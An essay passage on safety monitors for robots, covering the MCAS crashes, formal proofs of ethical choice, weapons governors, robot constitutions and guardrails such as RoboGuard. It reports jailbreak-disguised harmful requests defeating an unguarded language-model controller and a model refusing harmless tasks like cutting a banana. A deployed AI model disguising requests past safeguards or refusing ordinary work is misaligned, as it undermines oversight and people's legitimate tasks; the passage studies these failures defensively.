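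Suppose the controller and the monitor each miss one pedestrian in 100. If their misses are independent, they both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000. If the camera they share causes half of each one's misses, they both miss the same pedestrian about once in 200. The monitor still halves the number of missed pedestrians, but that number is about 50 times higher than it would be if the misses were independent.

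Giving the monitor its own sensor removes some of these shared faults. A different type of sensor is even better, because fog that blinds one camera will also blind a second. Uber's test car had a similar safeguard in Volvo's emergency braking system, but Uber had switched it off before the crash in Tempe.

Extra sensors also produce disagreements. With two, a monitor can detect that one of them is wrong but can't tell which. With three, it can take a majority vote, but if ice freezes two sensors at the same false reading, the vote will reject the one that still works.

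### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two airliners crashed because, in each case, an automatic system acted on a faulty reading from a single sensor. The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software on Boeing's 737 MAX that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift.

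MCAS intervened automatically when a measurement crossed a limit. It differed from the kind of constraint monitor Arkin built because it did not check the pilots' commands against a list of rules, but it depended just as much on its evidence. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, and MCAS used only one at a time.

MCAS could act when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the reading was too high, it moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to lower the nose. The pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on their controls, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. With a working sensor, MCAS would have stopped once the angle fell as the nose dropped, but a broken sensor could show a high angle throughout the dive.

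On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Fear of Landing's *NTSB Summary*, a post on an aviation blog, notes that the two sensors' readings differed by about 20 degrees throughout that flight and the one before it. This difference was clear evidence of a fault, but MCAS didn't compare the sensors.

People also missed at least three opportunities to catch the faulty sensor, according to the US House Transportation Committee, which investigated how a cockpit alert for disagreeing sensors had stopped working on the 737 MAX. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* reproduces the nine factors that Indonesia's investigators listed as contributing to the crash, including that the design of MCAS relied on a single sensor.

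On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people. Ethiopia's investigators concluded that the most probable cause was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false sensor reading, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. They attributed the false reading to electrical faults. The NTSB, the American accident investigation board, found instead that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane. Under either explanation, one faulty sensor was enough to start the dive.

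Boeing and the US aviation regulator had counted on the pilots to respond correctly if MCAS malfunctioned. The NTSB concluded that the crews in both accidents did not react as expected. A false reading could also set off other warnings, so the pilots had to work out what was happening while dealing with several alarms.

The FAA's summary of its own review (2021) listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second. Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors' readings and keeps MCAS off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. This is a sensible repair because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS.

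The drone at the unmapped hospital would cause harm because its governor failed to intervene, but MCAS caused harm by intervening. So did a driverless Cruise taxi in 2023, when it misjudged a collision and dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. Designers therefore can't make a monitor safe just by having it intervene whenever a sensor reports danger.

### Checking the evidence while the robot runs

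A monitor can look for signs of unreliable evidence by comparing sensors, as the revised MCAS does, or by comparing each reading with earlier ones. Uber's software changed its classification of Elaine Herzberg several times in less than four seconds. Any one of those labels might have been plausible, but the same object can't be a car one moment and a bicycle the next. A monitor could have treated the changes as evidence of an unidentified object ahead and slowed the car.

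These checks catch evidence that conflicts with other evidence. They wouldn't help the drone at the unmapped hospital, because its map and its camera both show a warehouse.

Qin and colleagues tested a monitor that keeps checking during an action, and it still missed nearly four in ten of the violations that arose when conditions changed partway through. A false reading like the one on the Lion Air flight could be harder to detect because it stays steady.

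### What "knows" means in a proof

Computer scientists have used model checking to prove that some robots choose correctly among their options. Model checking works through every possible execution of the robot's software, while an ordinary test tries only a sample.

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and two colleagues applied this method to software for unmanned aircraft. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) summarises the result: the software never carries out a plan it has identified as unethical unless it has no ethical plan. If every plan breaks some principle, it chooses the least unethical one. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) states explicitly that the software chooses the most ethical plan only "to the best of its beliefs".

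In this proof, the software "knows" whatever is stored in its memory, even if it is false. Dennis and Fisher explain that the plans came with labels listing the principles each would break, such as a rule against colliding with people.

Suppose an unmanned aircraft's engine fails, and the planner offers two emergency landings, one on a road and one in a field. The planner detects cars on the road and labels that plan as dangerous, but it misses a camper asleep in the field and gives that plan no label. The software chooses the field and kills the camper. The proof is still correct, because nothing in the software's memory identified the field landing as dangerous.

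Dennis, Fisher and Winfield found a related limit when they modelled a robot and two people on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. At each step, each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The robot could divert them by getting in their way. Its software simulated each possible move and ranked the outcomes, putting people's safety before the robot's.

The researchers couldn't prove that nobody would fall in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person who needed help. They did prove, for each person, that if the robot always believes the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that the person has fallen.

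A separate calculation showed that the first person never fell in, while the second had about a 72% chance of falling in. That figure was high largely because the robot's first move always took it to the far corner and because the grid was so simple. The result still shows that software can satisfy a proof about its choices and fail to save someone most of the time.

Dennis and colleagues also checked the software on its own, with four possible actions and every combination of predicted outcomes. If the software predicted that an action would put a person in the hole, it chose that action only when it predicted the same result for every other action. The check did not test whether the predictions were correct.

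These proofs are still worth having. If a robot with proven software hurts someone, investigators can concentrate on its sensors, its predictions and the rules its designers chose. Dennis and Fisher propose building robots in which separate components gather evidence about matters such as safety and privacy, and one central component weighs it. Engineers could then verify the central component's reasoning separately from the accuracy of the evidence.

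### Whether robots can tell combatants from civilians

An ethical governor for weapons needs evidence about who is a combatant, and roboticists disagree about whether a machine can supply it. Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, argued in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) that robots lacked adequate sensors, a definition of "civilian" that programmers could turn into code, and the common sense to interpret a battlefield.

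Sharkey wrote that a robot's sensors might detect a human being but could reveal little else about them. He noted that British teenagers defeated surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. This objection has weakened, because image-recognition software can now identify many kinds of clothing and equipment. But carrying a rifle is not a reliable sign that someone is a fighter, since a farmer may own one and a fighter may leave his at home.

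His second objection is stronger. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer little to work with. Sharkey accepted that some weapons have a weak form of discrimination. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon, circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database and dives at the radar if it isn't friendly. But it can't distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school, so it falls short of what the law requires.

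Sharkey also criticised the governor itself for depending on information from systems that others had yet to develop, and for being unable to tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. That criticism is fair, since Arkin's group assumed that accurate identification would become possible. Sharkey went too far in claiming that the governor had no inference engine, because the prototype's interpreter does draw conclusions from rules and evidence, though only simple ones.

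Arkin replies that robots' senses, unlike people's, will improve. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he points to radar that can see through walls and sensors that pick up sound and ground vibrations. He expects robots eventually to "pierce the fog of war more effectively than humans ever could". He thinks that in narrow situations they could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, "but not soon and not easily". He supported a moratorium until the technology meets international standards.

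Arkin is probably right that machines will detect many things that soldiers miss. But being a combatant is partly a legal status, and better sensors detect only physical facts. Radar might show four people behind a wall, and a vibration sensor might show that they are digging. Neither can establish whether they are burying a mine or repairing a drain. A person might not know, but could ask a neighbour or recognise the water company's uniform.

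A warship on the open sea is much easier to classify than a man in a town. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow accepts that restricting autonomous weapons to narrow settings may greatly reduce the problem of telling lawful targets from unlawful ones.

Sparrow is less willing to accept Arkin's standard of doing better than soldiers. He argues that it depends on a disputed moral view that judges actions essentially by their consequences. On that view, a drone that wrongly kills 50 civilians is preferable to soldiers who would have killed 60. Someone who rejects the view could answer that an attacker owes each person in the town a serious attempt to find out who they are, and that killing fewer people doesn't excuse skipping it.

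## When the rules do not fit the case

A robot can cause serious harm without breaking any of its rules, even if every sensor works, every map is current, and the monitor has every relevant fact right. The people who wrote the rules may have missed a case, used a vague word, or written two rules that conflict. Harm can also come from a series of steps, each of which the rules permit.

### Four ways a rule can fail

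A gap is a case that no rule covers. Suppose an enemy convoy stops beside a waterworks that stores chlorine, a poisonous gas, in a large tank. The drone recognises the convoy and the tank, and Arkin's evidence blackboard lists both. The prohibitions mention hospitals and cultural landmarks, but whoever wrote them did not think of chlorine. The governor permits the attack because no prohibition applies, an obligation to engage convoys does, and the damage estimate covers the blast but not the gas that would drift over the town.

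A missing obligation does less damage in Arkin's design, because the drone may attack only what an obligation specifies. Most civilian robots lack this protection. A delivery robot, for example, may do whatever its rules don't forbid, because nobody could list everything it may do on a pavement.

A term has open texture if it has clear cases but no sharp boundary. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule against vehicles in a park, which plainly bans cars but may or may not ban roller skates. "Surrender" also has open texture. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises both hands has surrendered. The case is less clear if he drops his rifle and runs for a bunker, or waves a white shirt with the rifle still on his back.

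In February 2007 the crew of an American Apache helicopter in Iraq radioed that two men they were pursuing wanted to surrender. According to US military logs that WikiLeaks published in 2010, a military lawyer replied that the men could not surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed them. The lawyer had to decide whether the men's behaviour counted as surrender, and more facts about them would not have settled that. A programmer could settle it in advance by having a drone accept a surrender only when a person's weapon is on the ground and both hands are above the shoulders, but the drone would then reject the surrender of a man who could not raise a broken arm.

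Two rules conflict when the robot can't meet both. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround", in which a robot must obey orders and also protect itself. When ordered to fetch a vital material from a dangerous place, it ends up running in circles.

Arkin's governor can't get stuck in this way, because a prohibition always overrides an obligation. A fixed ranking works well where doing nothing is acceptable, but sometimes it isn't. Suppose a rehabilitation robot must not enter a bathroom while a patient is inside, but must go to any patient who calls for help, and a woman calls from the bathroom. The robot may leave her on the floor with a broken hip if privacy ranks first, or intrude when she only wants a towel if help does. The designers can add an exception for falls, but then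 the robot needs a definition of a fall.

The fourth fault is a sequence of permitted steps that together do harm. Suppose a cleaning robot may not leave any object heavier than 20 kilograms in front of a fire exit. Someone tells it to clear a hall, and it stacks forty 5-kilogram chairs in front of the exit, one at a time. The exit is now blocked by 200 kilograms of furniture, but the robot hasn't broken its rule because each chair is under the limit.

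The same thing can happen with Arkin's drone. The governor might accept two expected civilian deaths per attack as low collateral damage. Twenty such attacks would kill about 40 civilians, but the governor doesn't keep a total. The ethical adaptor wouldn't react either, because each attack would do no more harm than predicted. Monitors of the kind Schneider studied keep a record of past steps, so one of them could block further attacks once the total reached a limit, but only if someone had thought to set that limit and written the rule.

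### Whether a table can judge proportionality

The rule of proportionality forbids "excessive" harm to civilians. That word also has open texture, and there is no common unit for comparing a child's death with the destruction of a radio mast. Arkin's prototype avoids this problem by comparing its damage estimate with the limit listed in its table for the target's military necessity.

The main objection is that the legal judgement depends on the circumstances, and a table leaves most of them out. A bridge may have great military value while an enemy column is approaching it, and almost none an hour after the last vehicle has crossed. The lawful amount of harm to civilians falls accordingly. The prototype would apply the same limit both times, because a person set it before the mission. An operator could update the limit in flight, but would then be making the hardest part of the judgement.

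People don't agree on the right answer either. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed NATO's bombing there. The committee thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to give the same relative weight to military advantage and harm to civilians. Whoever fills in the table therefore has to choose between values that reasonable people hold.

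Armies already put numbers on civilian deaths, which a defender of the table could cite. American forces, for example, have used casualty estimates to decide how senior an officer must approve a strike. A high estimate there sends the case to a person who can consider the bridge and the column, whereas the prototype uses the number to decide whether the drone attacks.

Arkin again answers that a robot only has to do better than soldiers, some of whom judge proportionality badly. A crude table that nobody can ignore under pressure might spare more civilians than a lieutenant's own judgement.

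This is a fair answer for mistakes that researchers can count, such as bombing a hospital. It is weaker for proportionality, because researchers can't count mistakes without knowing the correct verdicts. They could test the governor only on cases where a panel of military lawyers agreed. It might do well on those, but they would learn little about how it handles close cases, where a five-row table is most likely to go wrong.

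The post on OxPol raises an objection that would apply even to a governor that made no errors. It holds that an ethical act requires judgement, meaning the ability to tell meaningful alternatives apart and to bear responsibility for the choice. A stone never kills anyone unlawfully, but nobody credits it with respecting the law. On this view, a governor that spares a hospital complies with the law only in the same sense.

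The people in the hospital would surely still be glad of it. The objection has more force when the governor permits an attack and civilians die. Arkin's responsibility advisor identifies people who accepted responsibility for the mission, and the engineers bear some too. But the question in the post is what the engineers are responsible for, since they supplied the possible actions and never judged the particular case.

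### Law, orders and morality

Matthias argues that the governor concept also rests on "a fundamental confusion" of the properties of laws, just-war rules, rules of engagement and moral rules. These kinds of rules do differ in important ways. A commander can't suspend the laws of war, but an army can change its rules of engagement overnight and use them for political aims such as avoiding an incident near a border. Nobody issues moral rules, and people appeal to them when they think a law or an order is wrong.

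Arkin's software records whether each rule comes from a law or an order, but then uses both in the same formula. An attack that passes has only been shown to be consistent with the stored laws and orders. Matthias is right that the name "ethical governor" suggests such an attack is morally acceptable, although the software could work just as well under another name.

He also objects on political grounds, warning that experimental "moral" controllers threaten to produce "an ad-hoc regulation of ethical issues on the battlefield", beyond public scrutiny and democratic control. The prototype's designers, for example, decided that a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark and that targets at levels 3 and 4 justify the same harm to civilians, though delegates drafting a treaty might debate either point at length.

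In fairness, Arkin's group published these choices, so anyone can criticise them. But even if an army did the same, Parliament could not debate every threshold in a program the way it can debate a dozen principles, because there would be too many.

### Robot constitutions

Some of these faults arise because people have to turn rules into formulas before the robot meets the case. With a large language model, people can instead write the rules in ordinary language, and the model, which is trained on enormous amounts of text, applies them. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind call such a list of rules a robot constitution. The robot's software puts the list at the start of the text it gives the model.

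The researchers also had models write the rules. They started from ordinary photographs of homes and offices. One model proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator made the change. The first model then invented several contexts for the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each, and wrote rules against the bad instructions. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The contexts matter because picking up a chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot and wrong for a robot butler.

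Auto-amending is a process for finding and fixing gaps in a robot's rules. A model generates a case in which following a rule would go wrong, rewrites the rule to handle it, and repeats. For example, Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being, so a surgical robot following this law literally would refuse to make the first cut in a life-saving operation. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

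Their test, the ASIMOV benchmark, gives a model a situation, sometimes with a picture, and an instruction. The model answers whether the instruction violates the constitution, and the score is the share of answers that match people's judgements. Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions, all with Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also ran each test in an adversarial version that told the model to treat good as bad while still obeying its constitution.

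| Rules given to the model | Normal test | Adversarial test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Best generated constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is almost 26 percentage points higher than the result with no constitution, but most of that difference comes from the adversarial test. In the normal test the gain is about 4 points, and even this comparison is uneven because, without a constitution to violate, the model had to classify instructions by whether they were undesirable, which is a vaguer criterion.

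The three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3% in the normal test. Three words can hardly have taught the model anything, so the score probably came mostly from its existing sense of what people approve of. Sermanet and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the high scores of short constitutions. Longer rules helped more when the model's values had been inverted, because a rule like "do not leave the fenced area" means the same thing whatever the model's values are.

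The best constitution has 128 rules and about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. Amending a constitution doesn't always improve it. Five rounds of amendments raised the average score of one 32-rule constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds lowered the score of Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

Sermanet and colleagues also tested a constitution on a live video call. A model received video from a user's camera and judged instructions about a knife and whatever lay on a chopping board. It correctly allowed the user to cut a banana and refused when a hand was on the board. Another time, it refused to let the user cut the banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it classified as a living thing. The researchers describe the banana refusal as a lack of common sense and the egg as a moral question on which people disagree.

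These tests did not involve a robot. Sermanet and colleagues propose, but did not build, a separate "safety brain", an intervention layer that would check the main model's instructions before they reached the robot's body. They write that the constitutions are for research and not for uses that need safety guarantees.

### Whether the models know what a robot can do

A rule such as "do not lift more than you can carry" helps only if the model can tell what is heavy. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, which draws on reports from American hospital emergency departments and on safety standards for industrial robots.

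Given written descriptions of risky situations, the best models of September 2025 picked the most likely injury out of four options 92.3% of the time on average. The top scores were lower for judging how an action would affect the danger (74%) and how severe the remaining risk would be (66%). Models also did worse with video than with text, with GPT-5's accuracy dropping by 40 percentage points.

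The models did worst on tasks about the robot's own body. In one example, a robot could lift 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with both, and the model had to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could safely lift. Across 164 pictures with different limits, the models pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of the pictures, depending on the model, even though they had been given the limits.

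Jindal and colleagues improved a robotics model by training it on 200 examples that listed each object, marked whether it met the limit, and then gave the answer. The trained model broke fewer limits than any of the major models they tested. Newer models may also do better. But the benchmark only involves answering questions and pointing at pictures, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a robot would stop its arm in time.

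This limitation is common. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, notes that early tests mostly judged written answers and paid little attention to what happened when a machine acted on them. Google DeepMind has begun to test models in a role closer to a monitor's. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures, among other things, whether a model that plans a robot's work refuses unsafe requests from the model that moves the robot, and whether it asks a person for help when unsure. The announcement gives no scores.

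*ARC* (2026) points out that even a good score on the benchmark doesn't establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The paper promotes its own system for certifying robots, so this gap helps its case, but the gap is real. A model may correctly classify a chainsaw as dangerous, but someone still has to tell the robot whether it is working on a building site or in a nursery.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) pairs a language model's reasoning about safety with separate low-level systems, for example to avoid collisions. Those systems can stop an arm from hitting someone, but they can't detect that a cup contains bleach.

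### RoboGuard

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a system from the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University. The system is for robots whose main controller is a language model, which people can trick into making dangerous plans. RoboGuard also uses a language model to interpret general rules, then enforces the result with ordinary logic.

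It works in two stages. The first uses a separate language model, which the researchers call the root of trust. This model never receives the user's instructions, so a user can't talk it round directly. It receives three general rules (respect privacy, harm nobody, avoid hazardous areas), a list of the robot's possible actions, and a map of nearby places and objects. It reasons through each rule step by step and writes out what the rule requires in this scene, in a notation called temporal logic. For example,

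G(¬goto(region_1))

means that the robot must never go to region 1. G stands for "always" and ¬ for "not". If the map shows a construction site in region 1, the rule about hazardous areas could produce this formula.

The second stage checks the controller's whole plan against these formulas. The robot carries out the plan if it satisfies them; otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes behaviour that satisfies them.

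To test it, Ravichandran and colleagues wrote 70 harmful requests of seven kinds, such as blocking an emergency exit or secretly watching someone, and ran them in three simulated environments. The unguarded controller almost always refused when they made the requests directly. They then disguised the requests with an automated method for getting past a language model's refusals. They also tested a small wheeled robot, a Clearpath Jackal, with 35 harmful requests.

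| Test with disguised requests | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Simulation, attacker can see RoboGuard's internal workings | – | 5.2% |
| Real robot | 100% | 0% |

RoboGuard also let through all the harmless tasks, such as counting the chairs in a room, both in simulation and on the robot. These are strong results, and the large drop appeared in both settings. But the true failure rate could still be well above the observed zero. Even if the 35 requests were independent trials, a system that failed 8% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing them all, and they were probably not independent, because they were different wordings of only seven ideas.

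Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage always produces a plan that satisfies the formulas. They acknowledge that the robot's safety therefore depends on whether the first stage has written the right formulas. Most failures in the tests began in the first stage. In some scenes, the model had to identify a hammer as a possible weapon as well as a tool.

The model's reasoning had a large effect on how often attacks succeeded. One set of tests used the same written rules throughout. Attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time against the normal system, 12.8% when the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step, and 25.7% when they also made its output more random.

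Formulas can also be too weak for their purpose. To prevent the robot from blocking a place, the model's instructions include a suggested formula that requires the robot to leave eventually whenever it goes there. A robot that stood in front of a fire exit for an hour and then drove away would satisfy this formula, but it would not have done what a person meant by "don't block the exit".

### A governor that scores descriptions

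*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, March 2026) describes a design for robot arms that relies even more heavily on a learned model. "Neuro-symbolic" means that a system combines a neural network with explicit rules. The network is DistilBERT, a small language model, trained here on the ETHICS dataset of short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable conduct. The explicit rule compares a risk score with a limit.

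The governor reads a written description of the robot's task and calculates

R = 0.6p + 0.2(1 − m) + 0.2V

where p is the model's estimate of the probability that the task is unsafe, m is the larger of the two probabilities "safe" and "unsafe", and V is the variance of those two numbers. If R is below the limit, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe position.

The last two terms are supposed to account for the model's uncertainty, but as the model becomes less sure, 1 − m rises and V falls. With only two possible answers, R always rises when p rises, so the extra terms never change which of two tasks scores as riskier. A limit on p alone could therefore do the same job as a limit on R. The paper gives no value for the limit on R.

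On examples that the researchers had kept out of training, the classifier performed like this:

| | Classified as acceptable | Classified as unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable conduct | 1,173 | 324 |
| Unacceptable conduct | 419 | 866 |

The classifier got about 73% of the answers right, but it accepted a third of the unacceptable conduct and rejected 22% of the acceptable conduct. A conservative safety filter, as Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut describe the governor, would miss less and raise more false alarms. A lower limit could reduce the misses, but it would cause more needless stops.

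The training record also shows overfitting, where a model memorises its examples instead of learning a pattern that applies to new ones. The model's error measure fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05 on the training examples but rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on new examples.

The robot-arm tests used simulated task descriptions, not a physical arm, and included no measured comparison with another system. The governor has no view of the scene, which seems a more basic limit than its accuracy. The words "Hand the knife to the woman" are the same whether the arm holds the knife by the blade or the handle. The researchers intend their system to work alongside ordinary physical safety controls and plan to add vision.

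### What the learned model takes over

Language models probably help most with gaps in the rules. RoboGuard's general rule about hazardous areas could cover the chlorine tank, even though nobody wrote a rule about chlorine, if the model can identify the gas as poisonous and the map shows the tank. A formula in Arkin's database can't cover a new danger in this way. But if the model fails to identify a danger, the rules still don't cover it.

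The model now resolves almost all of the rules' open texture, deciding while the robot is working whether a hammer is a weapon or a banana is fragile. It can use context, which a fixed definition of surrender can't, but people can no longer read the definition beforehand and object to it. RoboGuard partly makes up for this by writing out formulas, which let an engineer inspect where the line was drawn in a particular scene, whereas the neuro-symbolic governor gives only a number.

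Conflicts are harder to assess, because the tests hardly included them. RoboGuard's three rules all forbid things, so a robot can usually satisfy them all by staying where it is. A rule that required the robot to fetch help through a hazardous area would be a more demanding test. When Sermanet and colleagues assembled their longer constitutions, a model left out new rules that introduced ethical conflicts. This makes the list more consistent, but it sometimes excludes a rule worth having. Sermanet and colleagues leave fully detecting and resolving conflicts to future work.

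Only RoboGuard checks several steps together for harm. It could reject a plan to pile forty chairs in front of an exit if its model generated a formula about the exit as a whole. The constitution tests and the neuro-symbolic governor judge one instruction or task description at a time. None of the three keeps a running total of harm across separate plans, which would be needed in the case of the drone on its twentieth attack.

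Writing rules in ordinary language partly addresses Matthias's complaint about public control. A nurse or a member of parliament can read "I should respect the privacy and property of others" and argue with it, which few of them could do with a Lisp program. But the company that trains the model largely determines what the sentence means in practice. A hospital could approve a constitution, later install a new version of the model, and find that the robot behaves differently even though the constitution is the same.

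## When blocking or stopping causes harm

When a monitor blocks an action, the robot still has to do something. In Arkin's governor this is the null response, and the design treats it as always acceptable. Written out, the argument for trusting a governor that blocks actions runs like this:

1. The governor sends the actuators either an action that has passed its checks or the null response.
2. An action that has passed the checks is permissible.
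3. The null response is always permissible.
4. Everything the governor sends to the actuators is therefore permissible.

Bad evidence and ill-fitting rules undermine the second step. The third step is easy to overlook because it holds for the laws of war as Arkin coded them. A drone that does nothing can't break a prohibition on attacking. Arkin and colleagues relied on the same idea when they suggested a system that could err only by failing to fire. The idea doesn't hold for other machines, or even for some weapons.

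### Four machines that do nothing

If a governor stops a drone from bombing a convoy, a military opportunity is lost, but the drone can often fly round and try again. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles may have only one chance. If its governor blocks the shot because an airliner is in the line of fire, the missile may kill the crew, though blocking could still be the right choice. Once a guided bomb has left the aircraft, it will hit its target if the governor sends no more commands. Sparing a bus that has just pulled up there therefore requires an action, such as steering the bomb into a field.

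The simplest way to stop a small four-rotor drone is to cut its motors. If its motors were cut 50 metres above a street, it would fall for about 3.2 seconds and hit the ground at roughly 31 metres per second (70 miles per hour), ignoring air resistance. Arkin's drone avoids this because its null response withholds only the weapon release and leaves the aircraft flying.

A surgical robot might freeze because the resistance on its blade exceeds a set limit. The patient keeps breathing, so the tissue keeps moving against the blade. If the robot has already nicked an artery, the bleeding continues until someone clamps it, and pulling the blade straight out could make the cut worse.

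A care robot finds a man unconscious on his kitchen floor, and its controller proposes calling his daughter. A privacy rule forbids sharing his medical information without his consent, so the monitor blocks the call. The robot then does nothing, and the man may die.

Doing nothing is safe only if the situation won't get worse by itself. That is usually true of a parked delivery robot or a bomb still on its rack, but not of an aircraft in the air or an injured man.

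### Harm caused and harm not prevented

An intervention causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it, and merely fails to prevent one that would have happened anyway. The falling drone is a clear case of an intervention causing harm. The frozen surgical robot may do both, since the nicked artery would have bled in any case, but the new cut from the stationary blade would not have happened if the robot had kept moving safely.

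In the care robot example, the man on the floor is just as badly off whether the monitor blocked the call or the controller never proposed one. Engineers still need to know which happened, because the fix for one fault would not correct the other. If the monitor blocked the call, they should add an exception to the privacy rule. If the controller never proposed a call, they need a monitor that can insert actions of its own.

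The harm an intervention causes also affects how readily a monitor should intervene. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, H the harm if it is real and the robot carries on, and F the harm the intervention itself does. If intervening removes the danger completely, it reduces the expected harm only when

p > F/H

If intervening does no harm, as the null-response argument assumes, the monitor should intervene on the slightest suspicion. If an emergency stop does 1 unit of harm and the danger would do 100, the monitor should stop the robot once the danger is more than 1% likely. Cutting the motors of a drone over a crowd might do 80 units of harm, so for the same danger the threshold rises to 80%.

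### The consequence engine

A monitor can predict what will happen if the robot stands still and compare that with the predicted results of its other actions, rather than assume that standing still is harmless. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot that does this with a "consequence engine", which simulates each possible action before the robot chooses one.

Their example is a robot near a person who is walking towards a hole. The engine scores each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with 4 for a low-speed collision:

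| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right and collides with the person, which keeps her out of the hole. A governor whose only rule was "never collide with a person" would block the one action that could save her.

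Winfield wrote on Robohub that the engine only rules out actions and doesn't choose what the robot should do. That is how it works, but if it rules out standing still and every other action except one, the effect is the same as ordering the robot to take the remaining action. The engine can produce a rescue only if the rescue is on its list of actions.

The engine also gives a person's fall a score of 10 whether the robot pushed her or failed to stop her, although many people think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Arkin's governor, at the other extreme, ignores the harm that inaction allows. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield accepts that his robot judges actions by their consequences. He adds that such a robot is easier to build than one based on duties or virtues, because a simulation can estimate consequences.

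### One rescuer and two people in danger

Winfield and two colleagues tested the engine with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena measuring 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. One e-puck was the rescuer, and others stood in for people. These proxy humans drove straight ahead and steered around obstacles, but they couldn't detect the hole, so the rescuer could save one by getting in its way.

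A camera system tracked the robots, and a laptop ran the engine. Twice a second, the engine took the robots' latest positions and headings and simulated the next 10 seconds for each of about 30 places the rescuer could go. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second of computing covered 300 seconds of simulated movement, enough for 30 moves. The scoring favoured moves towards the rescuer's own goal and, more strongly, moves towards any robot in danger.

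On its own, the rescuer avoided the hole every time. When one proxy human headed for the hole, the rescuer turned aside, blocked its path and saved it in every run. The paper doesn't give the number of runs for either trial.

The researchers then started two proxy humans at equal distances from the hole. The rescuer saved at least one in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%, which corresponds to these counts:

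| Proxy humans saved | Runs |
|---|---|
| Two | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| None | 14 |

The rescuer failed because the engine favoured neither proxy human, so the rescuer tried to save both at once and reached neither in time. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models, part 2*, calls this "dithering". The successes were mostly luck. The robots never started from exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected one danger slightly earlier and sent the rescuer towards that proxy human. If there was time afterwards, the rescuer went for the other one too.

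The engine starts afresh every half-second, with no memory of its last choice. This helps because its predictions become more accurate as the rescuer gets closer. But it probably also contributed to the dithering, since nothing committed the rescuer to a rescue it had begun.

Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for breaking ties, but they thought it should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. They were right that an engineer shouldn't quietly decide whose life matters more. But a random choice would have avoided that problem and probably saved somebody in more of those 14 runs. Leaving the tie unbroken was also a choice, and it is hard to think of an ethical theory that would recommend it.

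In the 2015 version, Dennis and colleagues made the engine a separate component that could work with different controllers. They replaced the combined score with the ranking that puts people's safety before the robot's. The engine adds up the harm to everyone at risk, and if several actions tie, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal.

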